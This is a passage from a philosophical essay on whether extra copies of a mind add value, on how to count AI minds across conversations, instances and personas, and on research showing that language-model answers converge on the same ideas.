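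Divergence between copies may have intrinsic value even when every attempt fails, if thinking is good for its own sake and repeated thinking counts for less. Twenty copies that fail while following different lines of thought would then have done something better than twenty that all make the same mistake, even though neither group discovers anything. But this example can't support the disputed claim that repeated thinking counts for less, because it assumes that claim.

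### Same chances, different futures

All these copies are statistically identical, because each has the same chance of success. This is true of both the copies in lockstep and the independent ones, so to tell how much copies will discover, we also need to know whether the chance events in their lives are independent. Two simulated Anas who get their random numbers from the same list will never differ, whereas two who get them from separate sources probably soon will.

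The LessWrong reader who saw no point in a second composer writing the same symphony took a different view of statistically identical copies. Two such copies of Beethoven in 1800 might write rather similar first symphonies but radically different ninth symphonies. Most of the second Beethoven's value would then come from his later work, and nobody in 1800 could know how much value that would be.

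It makes sense to decide whether to create such a copy by its expected value. The two Anas who sit down on Tuesday morning each have an independent one-in-five chance of finding the proof that day. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, compared with 0.2 for Ana alone. The second Ana therefore adds 0.16, the chance that she finds the proof and Ana doesn't. If the proof is worth 100 and we count it only once, her expected value that morning is 16, though by evening she will have added either 100 or nothing.

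Two statistically identical copies could, by an extraordinary coincidence, think and do exactly the same things all their lives. They would then be exact copies, and it is not clear why the fact that they could have turned out differently should add any value. The theorem that the second Ana might have proved is still unproved, and if she matters because of her capacity to discover things, a copy guaranteed to match the original has that capacity too.

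### Many runs of one AI model

A large language model contains a long list of numbers, called weights, and companies already use the same weights to run a huge number of conversations at once. These runs start out alike but diverge because users write different things and the system chooses each next word partly at random. People disagree about whether such systems have minds or create knowledge, but if the systems do, we need to know how many there are before we can ask what another one adds.

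*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, begins with an imaginary AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself, and asks whether these are one agent or seventeen. The article proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so the answer depends on what the instances believe and want, not simply on how many are running.

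Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the hardware is a poor candidate because different data centres may process successive steps of a conversation, and one processor may handle several conversations at once. Because a conversation can also pass from one model to another, Chalmers prefers to count "threads", which continue through such changes. Beckmann and Butlin favour counting a new "virtual instance" whenever the model changes.

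They also suggest counting minds by persona, the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. In one version, a new mind begins when the persona changes during a conversation. In another, all conversations in which the same model adopts the same persona belong to one mind.

An example shows how far apart these counts are. A company handles 1,000 conversations in an afternoon, using two models on fifty servers. The first model handles 900 of the conversations from start to finish. The other 100 start with the first model and then switch permanently to the second. The persona is always a helpful assistant, except that partway through ten of the 900, the first model drifts into another character, the same one each time.

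| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
| --- | --- |
| A model | 2 |
| A model and persona together | 3 |
| A server running a model | 50 |
| A thread | 1,000 |
| A virtual instance | 1,100 |
| A stretch of a virtual instance with one persona | 1,110 |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that any mind lasts through a conversation, because he thinks too little connects one step to the next apart from the transcript and the similarity of the model. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also reuses stored results of its earlier processing. In a small experiment, they altered a model's stored results without changing a word of the conversation. When they asked the model what it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a "language model" all ten times after. This is good evidence that more than the transcript carries over, though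 it comes from one model and doesn't show that a mind carries over.

Shiller distinguishes two ways of looking for minds, which helps explain the disagreement. One can start with a physical system and ask whether it works in the right way, or start with the right pattern of activity and find the hardware it runs on. Starting with hardware gives no natural count of minds here, because no single machine corresponds to one conversation. It is easier to find one mind per conversation by starting with patterns.

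The choice matters a good deal for ethics. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that one model on one cluster of processors might act as a hundred different virtual friends. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) observes that if Chalmers is right, and if such entities are or become conscious, a widely used model may involve many beings whose interests matter, perhaps one for every active conversation.

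However, the number of minds doesn't determine how much they are worth. *Unique Entity Ethics* infers from its continuous function that near-identical AIs doing near-identical tasks matter only slightly more than one of them, and that fears of a moral catastrophe are therefore probably exaggerated. This conclusion would be most important if each run could suffer, but that is also where it is least convincing, because a run's pain would be no less bad for being very similar to that of other runs.

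Counting all the runs as one mind wouldn't help either. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this way of counting with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer, Chanda, becomes a computer program. His captors wipe his memory every day and run several instances of him at once to get more work out of him. Even if all the instances are Chanda, running another one in misery adds to his suffering.

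### How alike are the runs?

If we value the runs for what they discover, it matters how similar their ideas are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used a standard program to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, although the settings allowed a lot of randomness. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

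These scores make the answers look more repetitive than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same average, 0.805, in fifteen newer models. But answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic and a style. So a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a model's fifty answers all express the same idea. People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, and nobody has yet measured how similar their answers to these requests would be.

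Still, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fifteen models with different weights tended strongly towards one idea. When a language model labelled the 750 metaphors they wrote about time, it classed 80.5% as comparing time to a river. A different origin therefore doesn't guarantee different ideas. Jiang and colleagues found two models that produced exactly the same motto for a social media page.

Suppose twenty runs with a similar tendency attempt a research problem. Sixteen try the most obvious approach, and either all succeed or all fail. The other four each try something different. If every approach has an independent 10% chance of working, the twenty runs amount to five attempts, and the chance of a solution is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. It would be 10% if all twenty took the same approach, and 88% if they were fully independent. The expected number of successful runs is two in all three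 cases. Metaphors may be a poor guide to research, though, and a strong tendency towards one approach is useful if that approach is usually right.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied by telling the models to answer as a poet known for startling images. One measure of how widely the answers spread rose from about 44 to 120. But the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. The 4.0 is uncertain because the labelling model couldn't classify many of the new answers. If it is roughly right, the added variety was mostly in how the models expressed their ideas.
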